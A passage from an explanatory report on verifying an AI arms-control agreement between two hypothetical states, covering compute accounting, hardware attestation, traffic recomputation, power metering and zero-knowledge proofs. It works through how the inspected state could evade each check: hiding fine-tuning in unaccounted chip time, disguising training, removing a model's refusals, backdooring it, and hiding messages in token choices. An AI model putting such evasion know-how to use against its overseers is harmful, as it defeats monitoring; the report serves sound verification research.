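If a separate full training run needs 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, it would occupy the whole cluster for about five and a half months, which B would notice. If B could account for all but 1% of the chip time, A would need about 46 years to complete the run in the remaining 1%.

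Fine-tuning is far cheaper. Models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and training takes roughly six operations per weight per token: two to produce an output and four to work out how to adjust the weight. Large models often use only some of their weights for each token, so the weights that count are the active ones. Suppose A fine-tunes a copy with 10¹² (a trillion) active weights on 10⁸ (100 million) tokens. ChatBIT's 100,000 military records would come to about that much if each were 1,000 tokens long. The compute is:

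6 × 10¹² × 10⁸ = 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP

A 1% remainder is about 9 × 10²³ FLOP a month, enough for 1,500 such jobs. One job would take 512 chips about an hour.

| What A does | Compute needed | Share of the cluster's monthly output |
|---|---|---|
| Separate full training run | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 550% |
| Fine-tuning a copy | 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 0.0007% |
| Changing filters or instructions | None | 0% |
| Downloading or stealing a model | None, unless A fine-tunes it | 0% |

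To rule out the fine-tuned copy by counting alone, B would have to account for more than 99.999% of A's compute. By comparison, the operators of South Africa's enrichment plant did not know the U-235 content of their own waste to within 10%. Counting compute could give B strong evidence against a separate full training run, but almost none about the other three routes. The methods below could reduce the amount of compute left unaccounted for, but none comes close to accounting for 99.999%.

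### Snapshots from the chips

Yonadav Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out the first detailed scheme for this kind of monitoring. (Chinchilla was a language model that the company DeepMind had presented the year before.) He wanted governments to be able to tell whether anyone was using large numbers of AI chips for a training run that broke agreed rules. The scheme has three parts:

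1. Each chip's built-in software occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in its memory, in a form that inspectors can retrieve later.
2. The developer keeps a training transcript, which is a record detailed enough to show how a run produced the weights in the snapshots. Inspectors repeat sampled segments of the run and compare the results.
3. Governments track chips through the supply chain, so that nobody can build up a large stock that inspectors don't know about.

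Inspectors could examine a sample of chips rather than every chip, because a large training run occupies many chips for a long time. Shavit calculated the sampling rates needed to catch a forbidden run within 30 days.

Sampling works for large training runs but can miss small ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of A's 100,000 chips saves one snapshot a day at a random moment, which makes 3 million snapshots a month, and B's inspectors examine 1,000 of them. If A spent the month training a forbidden model on a tenth of the chips, about 100 of the 1,000 snapshots would contain its weights. If A instead fine-tuned a copy on 512 chips for one hour, only about 21 of the 3 million snapshots would show it, and the inspectors would have a 0.7% chance of picking one.

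Shavit did not claim to solve this problem, and his scheme does not cover fine-tuning. He noted that someone could copy a model's weights undetected and run them on consumer graphics cards, which the scheme does not monitor. Publishing training transcripts would not prove that a developer had trained no undisclosed models, because a transcript can show that a declaration is correct but not that it is complete, in the IAEA's terms.

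### Checking a declared training run

A could forge the transcript. If it had trained the restricted model on a library of cyberattack techniques and wanted to hide this from B, it could hand over a transcript that omits the library. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, looked for ways to detect such a forgery. They call a method that does so a proof of training data.

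Their transcript contains the training data, the code and settings, and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during the run. An inspector could repeat the whole run and see whether it ends with the same weights, but a government that did this routinely would need as much compute as all its AI developers combined. Choi and colleagues combine three checks that need less compute.

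One way to check a training run is to repeat only the training between two neighbouring checkpoints. Small hardware differences keep the result from matching exactly, so the inspector has to allow some tolerance.

Another uses the fact that a model briefly predicts a passage unusually well just after training on it. The inspector calculates:

memorisation = average error on unseen text − error on the passage

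If the average error on unseen text is 3.0 and the error on the passage is 2.8, memorisation is 0.2. In genuine checkpoints, memorisation peaks right after the model trains on the passage and then fades. Checkpoints A made up would not show this peak. This check needs about 1% of the training data. Together with the third check, which fixes the order of the data, it uses about 1.3% of the original run's compute.

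The third check stops A from inventing a different dataset that would lead to the same weights. A has to compute a hash of its data, like the fingerprint of a weights file, and use it to set both the starting weights and the order in which the model sees the data. Changing a single character of the data would change both, and the checkpoints would no longer match the training run.

Choi and colleagues tried to cheat their own system, mostly using a small model with 124 million weights. In one attack, they joined the beginning of one training run to the end of another, as A might do to conceal what happened in the middle. The weights jumped abruptly at the join, and the memorisation of earlier data stopped there. In another attack, they secretly added computer code amounting to 5% of the data in one segment. The memorisation test missed this because an inspector can't test for data he doesn't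 have. But the weights had moved suspiciously far, and repeating the segment confirmed the cheating.

They admit that the checks would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments and cannot yet find backdoors, so A could still hide a password that switches off the restricted model's refusals. The method also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, in which the model earns rewards for good answers, because the model's own attempts generate the data as training goes on. A would probably use reinforcement learning to instil the refusals. B might then be able to check the restricted model's pre-training but not its refusal training, which matters most to B.

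B would also need hardware similar to A's and access to A's weights, data and code. A would be very unlikely to hand these over, so Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on an isolated cluster that both sides trust. Nobody has built one that would satisfy two rival states.

### Accounting for the rest of the chip time

A's chips do more than training, so Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* extends the idea to everything that runs in a data centre and calls this "compute accounting". The operator keeps a register of its chips' work, inspectors verify as much of it as they can, and the operator then argues that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a large training run, which is the violation Scher and Thiergart have in mind. They want verification to make cheating far harder, for example by making a forbidden run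 take more than a hundred times as long. In the example above, leaving 1% of chip-hours unverified would do this for a full run but would not slow down an hour of fine-tuning at all.

Even honest records leave gaps. During training, chips often discard intermediate results to save memory and calculate them again later. They therefore perform more operations than the job requires, and Scher and Thiergart warn that A could hide undeclared work in the difference. A could also hide work by under-reporting utilisation. If its chips ran at 40% while it reported 35%, the unreported five points would come to about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP a month, enough for some 20,000 fine-tuning jobs.

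Inspectors could try to recognise the type of work from outside, without reading A's code. Scher and Thiergart doubt that this would stop a determined state. In their example, training uses 40% of a chip's capacity and inference uses 20%, so A could run its training at half speed to make it look like inference. The run would then take twice as long or need twice as many chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and that classification becomes less accurate when a developer spreads training over several providers.

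A could make disguise harder by letting inspectors briefly read its code while they recorded the power use and network traffic of an approved job. Afterwards the inspectors would watch only these outside signals and ask questions about any changes. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors who had seen the code might have to live on site for a while, with limited contact with their own government.

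They are more hopeful about limiting the connections between chips. Large training runs need chips to exchange a lot of data, while a model that answers questions in text sends and receives very little. A data centre could group its chips into pods of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each pod and slow ones to the outside. Inspectors could check the cables and watch them with cameras without seeing any code. This would make a large run impractical, but a single pod could do the fine-tuning job above in just under four hours if it had enough memory.

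*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording fingerprints of all the data that enters or leaves a cluster, as evidence of how its chips were used. B could then pick recorded exchanges at random and ask A to reproduce them with the restricted model. This would be a useful check on declared inference, which A could otherwise use to hide a second model. The check would have to cover A's military clusters, and A would have to let somebody re-run real military requests.

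*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, a post on the AI safety site Alignment Forum, suggests keeping the chips busy with prescribed work instead. Operators would have to prove that this work took up more than 95% of their computation, which would leave less than 5% for secret training. On A's cluster, 5% would still be enough for about 7,500 fine-tuning jobs a month.

### How much a power meter misses

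A power meter on the cable into a data centre has an obvious attraction for B, because A's software can't falsify its readings. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how much hidden work such a meter would miss. A chip's power use is roughly:

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

The overhead covers things such as cooling and idle circuits. The energy per operation is difficult to estimate because it varies with the kind of arithmetic. Chips can work with numbers of different lengths, and shorter ones take less energy. Even at a fixed length of 16 bits, an operation on Nvidia's A100 chip used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on the numbers being multiplied. An operation on 8-bit numbers could use as little as 0.51 picojoules.

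A can exploit this range. It runs its declared work with numbers that take little energy, while B has to allow for the possibility that an honest operator used expensive ones. A spends the energy it saved on hidden work. In the worst case for B, the declared work takes up 42% of the chip's capacity, and the energy available for hidden work is enough for this share of the chip's capacity:

0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 0.26 ≈ 1.16

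The 0.26 comes from uncertainty about the overhead. The result can exceed 1 because Kimpson and colleagues measure a chip's capacity in 16-bit numbers, and the chip can process 8-bit numbers twice as fast. If it does 8-bit work in the 58% of its time that is left over, it can reach 1.16 times that capacity. This is a theoretical limit. In a test, they matched the total energy of an honest run and a cheating one, and the cheating run hid work equal to 41% of the chip's capacity.

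An inspector who knows more than the meter reading can narrow the range considerably:

| What the inspector has | Hidden work that could go unnoticed, as a share of the chip's capacity |
|---|---|
| A power meter and a check on the number format of the declared work | 116% |
| Also re-runs the declared work, with the chip's clock speed and data location known | 34% |
| Also assumes that the hidden work resembles the two AI workloads measured | 7.1% |
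| Also assumes that the chip stayed warm and loaded throughout | 5.9% |

These limits depend on some generous assumptions. Nobody can yet observe the clock speed in the way the second row requires, and without that observation, re-running the declared work barely helps. The hidden workloads were blocks of a language model running on real text, and A might find workloads that use fewer resources. Kimpson and colleagues also assumed a perfect meter and used a single type of chip. How to extend the results to a whole data centre is an open question.

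If they did carry over to A's cluster, even the 5.9% limit would leave room for about 25,000 fine-tuning jobs a month. A meter alone would not reliably expose a full training run either. With 41% of peak capacity available for hidden work, A could complete the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run in less than five months. This estimate probably overstates what A could do, since the hidden work in the test used 8-bit numbers, which Kimpson and colleagues do not consider viable for training a frontier model from scratch. B would still need to combine the meter with other checks.

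### Chips that nobody counted

The accounting covers only the chips on B's list. If A kept 2,000 H100s off the list and ran them at 35% utilisation, they would need more than 22 years to complete the full training run, but only about 15 minutes to fine-tune the copy.

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for undeclared data centres (covered in a later section). Fewer than 20 facilities make the most advanced AI chips, so new chips are comparatively easy to track. But millions were already in use when they wrote, and they knew of no central register. B could still expect to find most of A's chips, which would be enough to make a secret full training run very difficult.

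Consumer graphics cards are another problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes a compute threshold as the amount above which a violation becomes possible and all compute has to be verified. The paper considers only specialised AI chips and leaves consumer cards and ordinary processors to later research. If a threshold were low enough to catch fine-tuning, inspectors would have to monitor very small clusters and perhaps some consumer cards.

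### Chips to run the second model

The number of chips A would need to run a second model can be roughly estimated from the compute used per token. Inference takes about two operations per active weight per token, so a model with a trillion active weights needs about 2 × 10¹² FLOP per token. At the 20% utilisation in Scher and Thiergart's example, an H100 would produce about 100 tokens per second.

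The minimum number of chips needed to run a model depends on how much memory its weights take up. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a terabyte of weights needs at least 13 chips, or in practice two standard servers with eight chips each. Those 16 chips would produce about 1,600 tokens per second. If an agent trying to break into a network produces 50 tokens per second, the chips could run 32 such agents continuously.

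| Agents working at once | H100 chips needed | Share of A's cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 16 | 0.016% |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 50,000 | 50% |

These numbers are illustrative and leave out the compute needed to process what the agents read, which may be considerable. Serving techniques that save compute would have the opposite effect. A might need only a few dozen agents to get into one grid operator's network, and it could easily run them within a 1% remainder. An attack on all of B's infrastructure at once might take many thousands, and if A kept them running for weeks, B should see that A's declared work no longer matched its chip time. Counting compute can therefore limit how heavily A secretly uses a second model, but it cannot show whether A has one.

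This limit matters less if A is willing to be discovered. On the day of an attack, it could stop its declared work and use the whole cluster for the second model.

### Cheaper training and scattered chips

Better algorithms also make a secret full run easier to hide. At the lowest rate of progress that Barnett cites, threefold a year, the run that now takes A's cluster five and a half months would shrink as follows:

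| Years from now | Compute for the same capability | Time on the whole cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 5.5 months |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 55 days |
| 3 | 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 6 days |
| 5 | 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 16 hours |

If B could not explain 1% of A's chip time, A could use that time for about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training over a year. After about three and a half years of progress, rather than five, that would be enough to train a model as capable as today's. States with more compute would have better models by then, but B has given up frontier AI, and a model at today's level might remain dangerous to it.

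Distillation, in which developers train a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, takes less compute. If A trained a model with 100 billion active weights on a trillion tokens of the restricted model's output, the training would take about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, which fits in a 1% remainder for one month. Producing the text would take another 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but A could collect the text from declared work such as ordinary programming. The smaller model would probably be less capable than the restricted model, but it would acquire some of its skills. It might not acquire the refusals if A left them out of the training text.

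A could also split a run between several sites. Scher and Thiergart note that Google trained its Gemini models across multiple data centres, and they worry that sites with around 5,000 chips could together carry out a large run. Inspectors might then have to monitor fairly small sites. If A rented chips from several cloud companies, none of them would see the whole run, so *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* recommends that providers share information about their customers.

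### Breakout time

Even if B somehow established that A had no second model, this might not stay true for long. Nuclear experts use the term "breakout time" for how long a state would need to produce enough material for a bomb after deciding to build one. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran was meant to lengthen this from two or three months to about a year, to give other countries time to respond.

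The equivalent for A is the time between deciding to use a second model and having one that works. If the restricted model depends on a filter for its refusals, A could switch the filter off in a few minutes. If A kept the base model, it could copy a terabyte of weights over a fast network connection in about 15 minutes. Fine-tuning a copy would take about an hour on 512 chips, plus perhaps some days to prepare the examples and test the result, though A could do much of the preparation in advance on ordinary computers. Only a separate full training run would give B months of warning.

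Even if inspectors finished a perfect search at noon on Monday and found no second model, A could have one by that evening. A sampling scheme designed to catch a training run within 30 days would be too slow, and cloud reports sent twice a year would be even slower. If B repeated the search every week, it would learn only that A had no second model on the days it searched.

Restrictions on the chips could lengthen breakout time. The Alignment Forum post on slowing AI training suggests wiping the chips' memory every few minutes, which would destroy new weights before anyone could save them. Its author thinks this would probably make training with current algorithms infeasible, and guesses that working around it would take at least a year unless AI systems sped up the research. Wiping memory would also obstruct an hour-long fine-tuning job, but only on chips that inspectors control.

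Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a model's weights in a few closely monitored data centres, so that all inference takes place there. If inspectors could be sure that no copy had left, A would have no copy to fine-tune elsewhere. This would require security that keeps out A's own intelligence services, which could take many years to develop. The security would also have to begin before A made its first copy.

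B might gain more time if the restricted model lacked the skill to attack a power grid than if it had the skill but refused to use it. Removing a refusal takes about an hour in the example above, while teaching a missing skill could take much more data and compute. But A will want its model to write software and find flaws in A's own systems, which takes largely the same skill as attacking B's.

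## Attesting which weights are running

B could ask for proof of which model A's chips ran, instead of working out how much they could have computed. In July 2026 leading figures at the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026) gives examples of claims that such tools should make checkable: that a set of chips is doing only inference, that the model on them is a specific one that has passed certain tests, or that a training run is following agreed code and data. The last of these would need the proofs of training data covered earlier. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm that builds prototypes of these tools, wants governments and companies to say which claims matter most.

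B would choose the claim about a specific model, because it matches "this is the model in use". Naci Cankaya's *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (2026), a working draft, describes a whole system for checking such claims. Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, assumes that the two sides are hostile states with the best hackers in the world. The inspected state wants to cheat without being caught, and the inspecting state wants to steal the other's secrets.

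### Signed statements from the hardware

Every version of this check starts from the weight fingerprint that A would give in its declaration. B tests the restricted model, and the model's fingerprint goes on a list of permitted weights. A list of forbidden weights would not work, because A could change one weight in a forbidden model and the new fingerprint would not be on the list.

B cannot calculate the fingerprint itself unless A hands over the file, which would give a frontier model to a state that has promised not to build one. A trusted execution environment (TEE) offers a way round this. It is a walled-off part of a processor in which code runs out of reach of the machine's owner. The manufacturer gives each processor a secret key, and the processor uses it to sign statements about the code inside. Such a signed statement is an attestation. A check would go like this:

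1. B sends the machine a new random number, so that A can't reuse an old statement.
2. Software in the protected area reads the weights and calculates their fingerprint.
3. The processor signs the fingerprint and the random number together.
4. B checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key and looks for the fingerprint on the list.

B also has to know that the software in step 2 calculates the fingerprint correctly. In *Attestable Audit* (2026), that software is an open-source program that runs the model. B can read its code, and the hardware signs a measurement of the program, so B can tell that A hasn't swapped it for another. The weights stay secret. The same design could link B's tests to the fingerprint if an auditing program in a protected area put B's requests to the model and issued a certificate with the fingerprint and the score. Without that link, B would know that A's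 chips were running a particular file, but not whether it was the one that refused B's requests.

Having the hardware sign every answer would be slow. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) therefore calculates the fingerprint once, when the machine starts, and then signs one statement for each batch of work. Larger batches reduce the overhead per request.

This is the cheapest method in this section, but B has to trust the chip's manufacturer. According to *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a paper on proving which model an online service runs, attestation relies on the manufacturer's keys and built-in software, and it works only on particular chips, which do not include Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. The secrecy such hardware offers would probably not withstand everything a state could do, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier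 AI*, a brief by independent scientists.

### Recording the traffic and recomputing a sample

Cankaya's overview avoids relying on any chip that both states would have to trust. It fills in the steps of the traffic-recording idea from the last section:

1. Devices called network taps sit on the cables between the chips and the outside world. They calculate a hash of each slice of traffic and send B only the hashes.
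2. A keeps the traffic itself, with an index that shows which hashes belong to which request.
3. Later, B picks some of the hashes at random.
4. A puts the matching traffic and the weights into a sealed room in its own data centre. Computers there confirm that the traffic fits the hashes and that the weights are on the permitted list, and then run the request again.
5. Only a verdict leaves the room.

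A can't rewrite the record, because B already has the hashes. If A can't produce the traffic behind a hash, it fails the check. If the second run gives a different answer from the one that left the building, either A has misdescribed the job or the equipment has malfunctioned.

B doesn't need to recompute much. Suppose that a share f of the outputs came from weights other than the declared ones, and B recomputes n outputs chosen at random. Each one has a chance of 1 − f of being honest, and the chance that all n are honest is (1 − f) multiplied by itself n times. So

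chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With f = 1% and n = 100, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%. With n = 500, it is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%. The total number of outputs doesn't appear in the formula, so checking a large data centre takes no more samples than checking a small one.

In the last section, 16 of A's 100,000 chips were enough to run 32 agents against B's grid. If all the chips produce output at the same rate, the share is 0.016%:

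| Share from other weights | 100 recomputed | 500 recomputed | 3,000 recomputed | 18,700 recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 99.3% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 39% | 95% | almost 100% |
| 0.016% | 1.6% | 7.7% | 38% | 95% |

B could check as many samples as the last column requires. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) cites figures that put a request to a typical model at about 6,000 tokens, including the text the model reads. At that size, 18,700 requests are about 112 million tokens, which two servers handling a combined 1,600 tokens a second would process in about 19 hours. If A ran the agents on only one day a month, B would need about 560,000 samples from that month, which would take the same servers 24 days. The checks would take less time in practice, because a model can read an existing answer several times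 faster than it can write one.

Recomputation is a big improvement on counting compute, which could not rule out a fine-tuned copy. It could expose such a copy when A used it, even on a few chips, but only if the copy's outputs crossed a tap and B could tell that they came from the wrong weights.

### How well a second run can tell models apart

Running the same request twice on the same model often gives different text. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 runs of one request gave 80 different answers, even though the model was set to always choose the most likely token. Chips round the results of their arithmetic, so the order in which they add numbers affects the total, and that order depends on what else the machine is doing.

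Models usually also choose each token partly at random. Karvonen and colleagues removed this variation by having both sides use the same seed, the number that determines the random choices. More than 98% of tokens then matched exactly. For the others, they measured how far the provider's token fell short of the trusted copy's choice, and averaged this over many tokens. With a false alarm rate of 1%, the method needed about 300 tokens to identify, almost perfectly, a model with weights compressed to 4 bits. If the provider also sent a compressed record of the model's activations, two tokens were enough.

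A fine-tuned copy might be harder to catch, because the main experiments varied numerical precision, settings and seed, but not training. A copy with its refusals removed might answer a question about tax almost exactly as the original does, and B would then need a longer sample. If B recognised only half of the copy's outputs, the chance of detection would fall to 1 − (1 − f/2)ⁿ, and 500 checks would catch a 1% share 92% of the time instead of 99.3%. The outputs B most wants to catch would be easier to recognise, because the restricted model would have refused to write them.

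False alarms are a bigger problem. If 1% of honest outputs failed, 500 checks of an honest A would produce about five failures, as many as B would expect if A used other weights for 1% of its work. B could not use those failures to accuse A of breaking a treaty.

Cankaya therefore tries to make the second run match exactly. He finds that the rounding is predictable if A logs the type of chip, the exact weights, how it divided the model among chips, the software versions and the number of requests the chips handled together at each step. His emulator, a program that imitates Nvidia's chips on ordinary processors, predicted the results inside parts of a small model on four types of chip. In one part, all 71 million numbers compared were identical. With exact matching, an honest output would always pass, and a failure would point to a false record or a fault.

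He estimates that checking 3,200 requests a day for a model with 100 billion active weights would take about three high-end server processors, and at least ten times as many once the program imitated every rounding step. The demonstration covered only inference on Nvidia chips, and some compressed models behaved randomly. A reader of the overview objected that exact repetition would require A to freeze or keep retesting all its software, which would push serious work onto chips outside the scheme. Cankaya replied that inference software already gives repeatable results in fixed conditions. The reader accepted this for inference but not for training.

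Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with the method of Karvonen and colleagues on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a startup, has set up H100 servers for a government-funded team to attack, and the team publishes its results even when a defence fails. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes a full gateway that nobody had built when the paper appeared, and estimates that a few engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

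### Erasing the memory

B could also check that a group of chips has no room for a second model. B fills the chips' memory with random data, which A can't compress, and then gives A a short deadline to return randomly chosen pieces of it. If some of the memory still held weights, some of the data would be missing.

A pod of 128 H100s has about 10 terabytes of memory, so a terabyte of weights would take up about 10% of it. By the same sampling formula, if B asked for 50 pieces, it would have a 99.4% chance of requesting at least one that A had no room to store.

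A could keep the missing data on another machine and fetch it when asked, so the deadline must be too short for that. According to the overview, nobody has publicly shown that a probe on the network can tell one server's memory from another's by timing the response. Filling a pod's working memory would take tens of minutes, and filling its disks would take hours. Spending half an hour a day on this would use about 2% of A's chip time.

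The result holds only for the moment of the check, because A could load a copy from elsewhere a minute later. Erasure would be more useful as a clean start. If B watched the chips being erased, saw the permitted weights load and had taps on every cable, any other weights would have to enter through a tapped cable or be produced inside.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing why. Here the statement would be "the weights with this fingerprint produced this answer to this request". B could check the proof on its own computer without seeing the weights, and neither side would need a sealed room.

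A would have to do far more computing to produce the proof than to produce the answer. One system, zkLLM, needs about 803 seconds on one A100 chip to prove a single pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion weights. At that speed, 500 proofs would take one chip nearly five days. The overview estimates that proofs for a model 100 times larger would take ten times as long, so 500 of them would take 46 days on one chip or half a day on about 100. According to *FlashProve-Next*, FlashProve is the most efficient known system, and its proving time per chip is 71 to 93 times what an ordinary server needs to read the same text.

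With this much overhead, A could prove a sample of its outputs but not all of them. The proofs also use whole numbers, while AI chips use rounded fractions. *FlashProve-Next* points out that the results can diverge on long texts, and then an honest provider can't produce a valid proof. Cankaya treats these proofs as a fallback to use once they mature.

| Method | What a pass shows | Current cost |
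|---|---|---|
| Signed statement from a TEE | This machine loaded the permitted weights, if the chip maker's keys are sound | Low: one fingerprint at startup, one signature per batch |
| Recomputing a sample | Few or none of the recorded outputs came from other weights | A few servers, plus the taps and a sealed room |
| Memory-erasure check | These chips had no room for other weights at that moment | Tens of minutes for memory, hours for disks |
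| Zero-knowledge proof | The permitted weights produced this output | Roughly 70 to 90 times the computing for reading the same text |

### From "these weights ran" to "nothing else ran"

Each of these methods verifies only particular chips or outputs. If 99,984 of A's 100,000 chips attest that they are running the restricted model, every attestation can be genuine while the other 16 chips run the second model. B can conclude that nothing else ran only if the scheme always covers every chip capable of running a dangerous model and B would accept every file on the permitted list.

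If B knows about the 16 chips, it can notice that they report nothing and ask why they are not in the scheme. It can't do this for chips it has never heard of. Another reader of the overview argued that the system fails if A can build data centres that B doesn't know about. Cankaya agreed that tracking chips comes first and left it out of his design, and *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* also leaves out undeclared chips. Attestation still makes B's task simpler, because instead of having to find out where A's chips are and what each of them was doing, B mainly has to worry about chips that nobody has counted.

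The permitted list could fail even if B knew about every chip. A's chips also recognise speech, read satellite images and forecast the weather, and all the software for this would need entries. An image model that was never trained to refuse requests may be harmless to B, but A might also ask to list an unrestricted model for finding weaknesses in its own networks. If B agreed, A would have a second model with B's approval. A would also change its models often, and each change, including storing the weights at lower precision, creates a new fingerprint. If approval took weeks, A's agencies would press for exceptions, and an exception for military sites would defeat the purpose of the list.

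A second model on monitored chips would still have to get its results out past the taps. Recomputation leaves a little freedom in the choice of tokens, which A could use to hide messages in ordinary answers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* puts the leftover capacity at about 0.1 bits per token, so a cluster producing 10 million tokens a second could smuggle out about 1 million bits a second. That is far more than the roughly 27,000 bits a second needed by 32 agents each writing 50 tokens a second, at about 17 bits per token. The 1 million figure assumes that A's chips are fully busy and that A controls every answer. Exact recomputation would remove most of this freedom, which is another reason to want it.

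### Safeguards, system prompts and ordinary requests

Checking against a list of weights would not reveal the third route to a second model, because changing the filters or the system prompt doesn't change the weights' fingerprint. So B would want a list of approved packages, each containing the weights, the program that runs them, the filters and the system prompt.

Attestation can technically cover the system prompt and the software around a model as well as its weights. *Trusted Model Environment* signs a statement that a specific model, given specific inputs and a specific system prompt, produced a specific output. *Attestable Audit* measures the program around the model, so B could notice if A had removed a filter from that program. Cankaya's overview recommends that states report and approve this software as well as the model, even for models used only internally. Each agency that wrote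 its own system prompt would need another entry on the approved list, so B would probably have to accept a standard text with a few blanks for agencies to fill in.

What A's officers type into the blanks, and afterwards, can't be listed in advance. An officer could tell the restricted model that B's grid is a training range while using permitted weights, an approved prompt and an intact filter. Cankaya calls the secret use of permitted models for forbidden purposes the hardest violation to defend against. He proposes that AI programs in the sealed room read the sampled requests and report only whether something looks forbidden. These programs would have to recognise that an address in a request belongs to B's grid, not A's training range, and A would have to let them read real military orders. Readers of the overview also worried that the programs would flag many innocent requests, and that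 A could hide violations among the false alarms until B learned to ignore them. Cankaya says that how to tell a fault from a violation is still an unsolved problem.

### Who makes the hardware

A and B would probably not trust the same chips. If the chip maker is based in A, B would be relying on a company that A's government can pressure. Cankaya proposes that each side distrust any processor it did not make and assemble at home. He quotes a review of three decades of work on nuclear treaties, which concluded that there is still no accepted way to prove that an electronic system has no vulnerabilities.

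His design limits shared equipment to parts simple enough for both sides to inspect, such as optical splitters, which are pieces of fused glass that copy a light signal into two cables. A can use a splitter to read everything B's taps send out, and recalculate the hashes to make sure the taps send nothing else. The sealed room would hold at least three sets of computers, one trusted by A, one by B and one by a third party. Nothing would leave unless all three agreed.

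This would suit two great powers better than it suits B. A country that has given up frontier AI may have no factory that can make the processors for its own taps, and would have to use an ally's. The UN board's brief suggests neutral data centres that the parties build and guard together, which might help a country like B. Experts disagree widely on whether checks built into hardware can work between states. According to the brief, the most optimistic think it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while others think it is impossible.

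### Keeping A's secrets

A understandably objects to the sealed room, because it would put A's most valuable weights next to computers that B had chosen. A malicious computer could leak one bit through the room's verdict each time it deliberately disagreed with the others, so the two states would have to agree on how many faults to tolerate. Cankaya would accept a little leakage from the rest of the data centre but almost none from this room. He wants the room inside A's own building so that A's secrets never have to leave it, even in encrypted form.

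States may be able to reach a deal while keeping their weights secret. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026), of Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that AI systems can keep tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did, and that modern cryptography can prove this to outsiders without revealing the weights. Cankaya, at Berkeley, proposes something similar. Dong adds that the checks would have to be continuous and that rivals would have to design them together. Beijing would see an evaluation system built around American companies' closed models as a tool of those companies.

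### Chips outside the data centre

Taps and sealed rooms need a guarded building with a known set of cables. Armed forces also put chips in vehicles, ships and field headquarters, and B's inspectors could not watch the cables in a vehicle on patrol. A TEE might still sign a statement there, but the unit would have to transmit it to B, and a commander who is trying to stay hidden won't want to do that.

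The two states could agree to leave such units out and limit the memory each may carry. A vehicle with two H100s has 160 gigabytes, far too little for a terabyte model. But at one byte per weight it could hold a model with 100 billion weights, like the distilled one in the last section. The limit would therefore keep A's best model out of the field, but not every model that could hurt B. Several vehicles connected by cable could also hold a larger model.

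## Inspections and the Soviet biological weapons programme

Taps and signed hardware reports work only where A allows them. For a closed base, B could ask to send inspectors instead. The closest precedent for what they might face is the Soviet biological weapons programme. In April 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids states to develop, produce or keep germ weapons. By then it had already decided to expand its programme, and it hid much of the work in institutes that looked civilian.

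The convention gave countries no right to inspect one another. According to Cross (2021), American officials thought the Soviet Union was unlikely to accept inspections on its territory, and the US negotiator called the treaty a "gentleman's agreement".

### Biopreparat

In the early 1970s, Soviet biologists wanted money for the new field of genetic engineering and found that promising weapons was the best way to get it. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes a top-secret 1971 order that set up Biopreparat, which posed as part of the civilian drug industry but reported to the military's General Staff. The disguise worked because the country had a large, genuine industry that used microbes to make medicines and food supplements. In 1974 the government also launched a real civilian biotechnology programme.

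Biopreparat employed several thousand scientists and technicians, and estimates for the whole weapons programme run as high as 65,000 people at dozens of sites. One plant, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, was ready to make tons of anthrax on Moscow's order. Zilinskas lists 15 disease agents that the programme turned into weapons, including smallpox, plague and several viruses that kill livestock. The state classified this work more strictly than its nuclear weapons because, unlike them, it was illegal.

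Some of the people who ran the programme may have believed that the Americans were cheating too. President Nixon had ended the US programme in 1969, and in August 1972 a Soviet delegation toured the former weapons laboratories while the Americans were converting them to cancer research. Its leader complained that the visit was superficial. Secret-police briefings told Soviet weapons scientists that the American work was continuing, and the theory in Moscow was that it had moved to universities and private companies. An honest A could face the same suspicion from B, which might tour an empty building and conclude that the second model was somewhere else.

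### Suspicion and a defector

In 1979 anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk, just downwind of a military biological site. At least 68 people died, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. American officials disputed this throughout the 1980s but could not settle the matter from outside the country.

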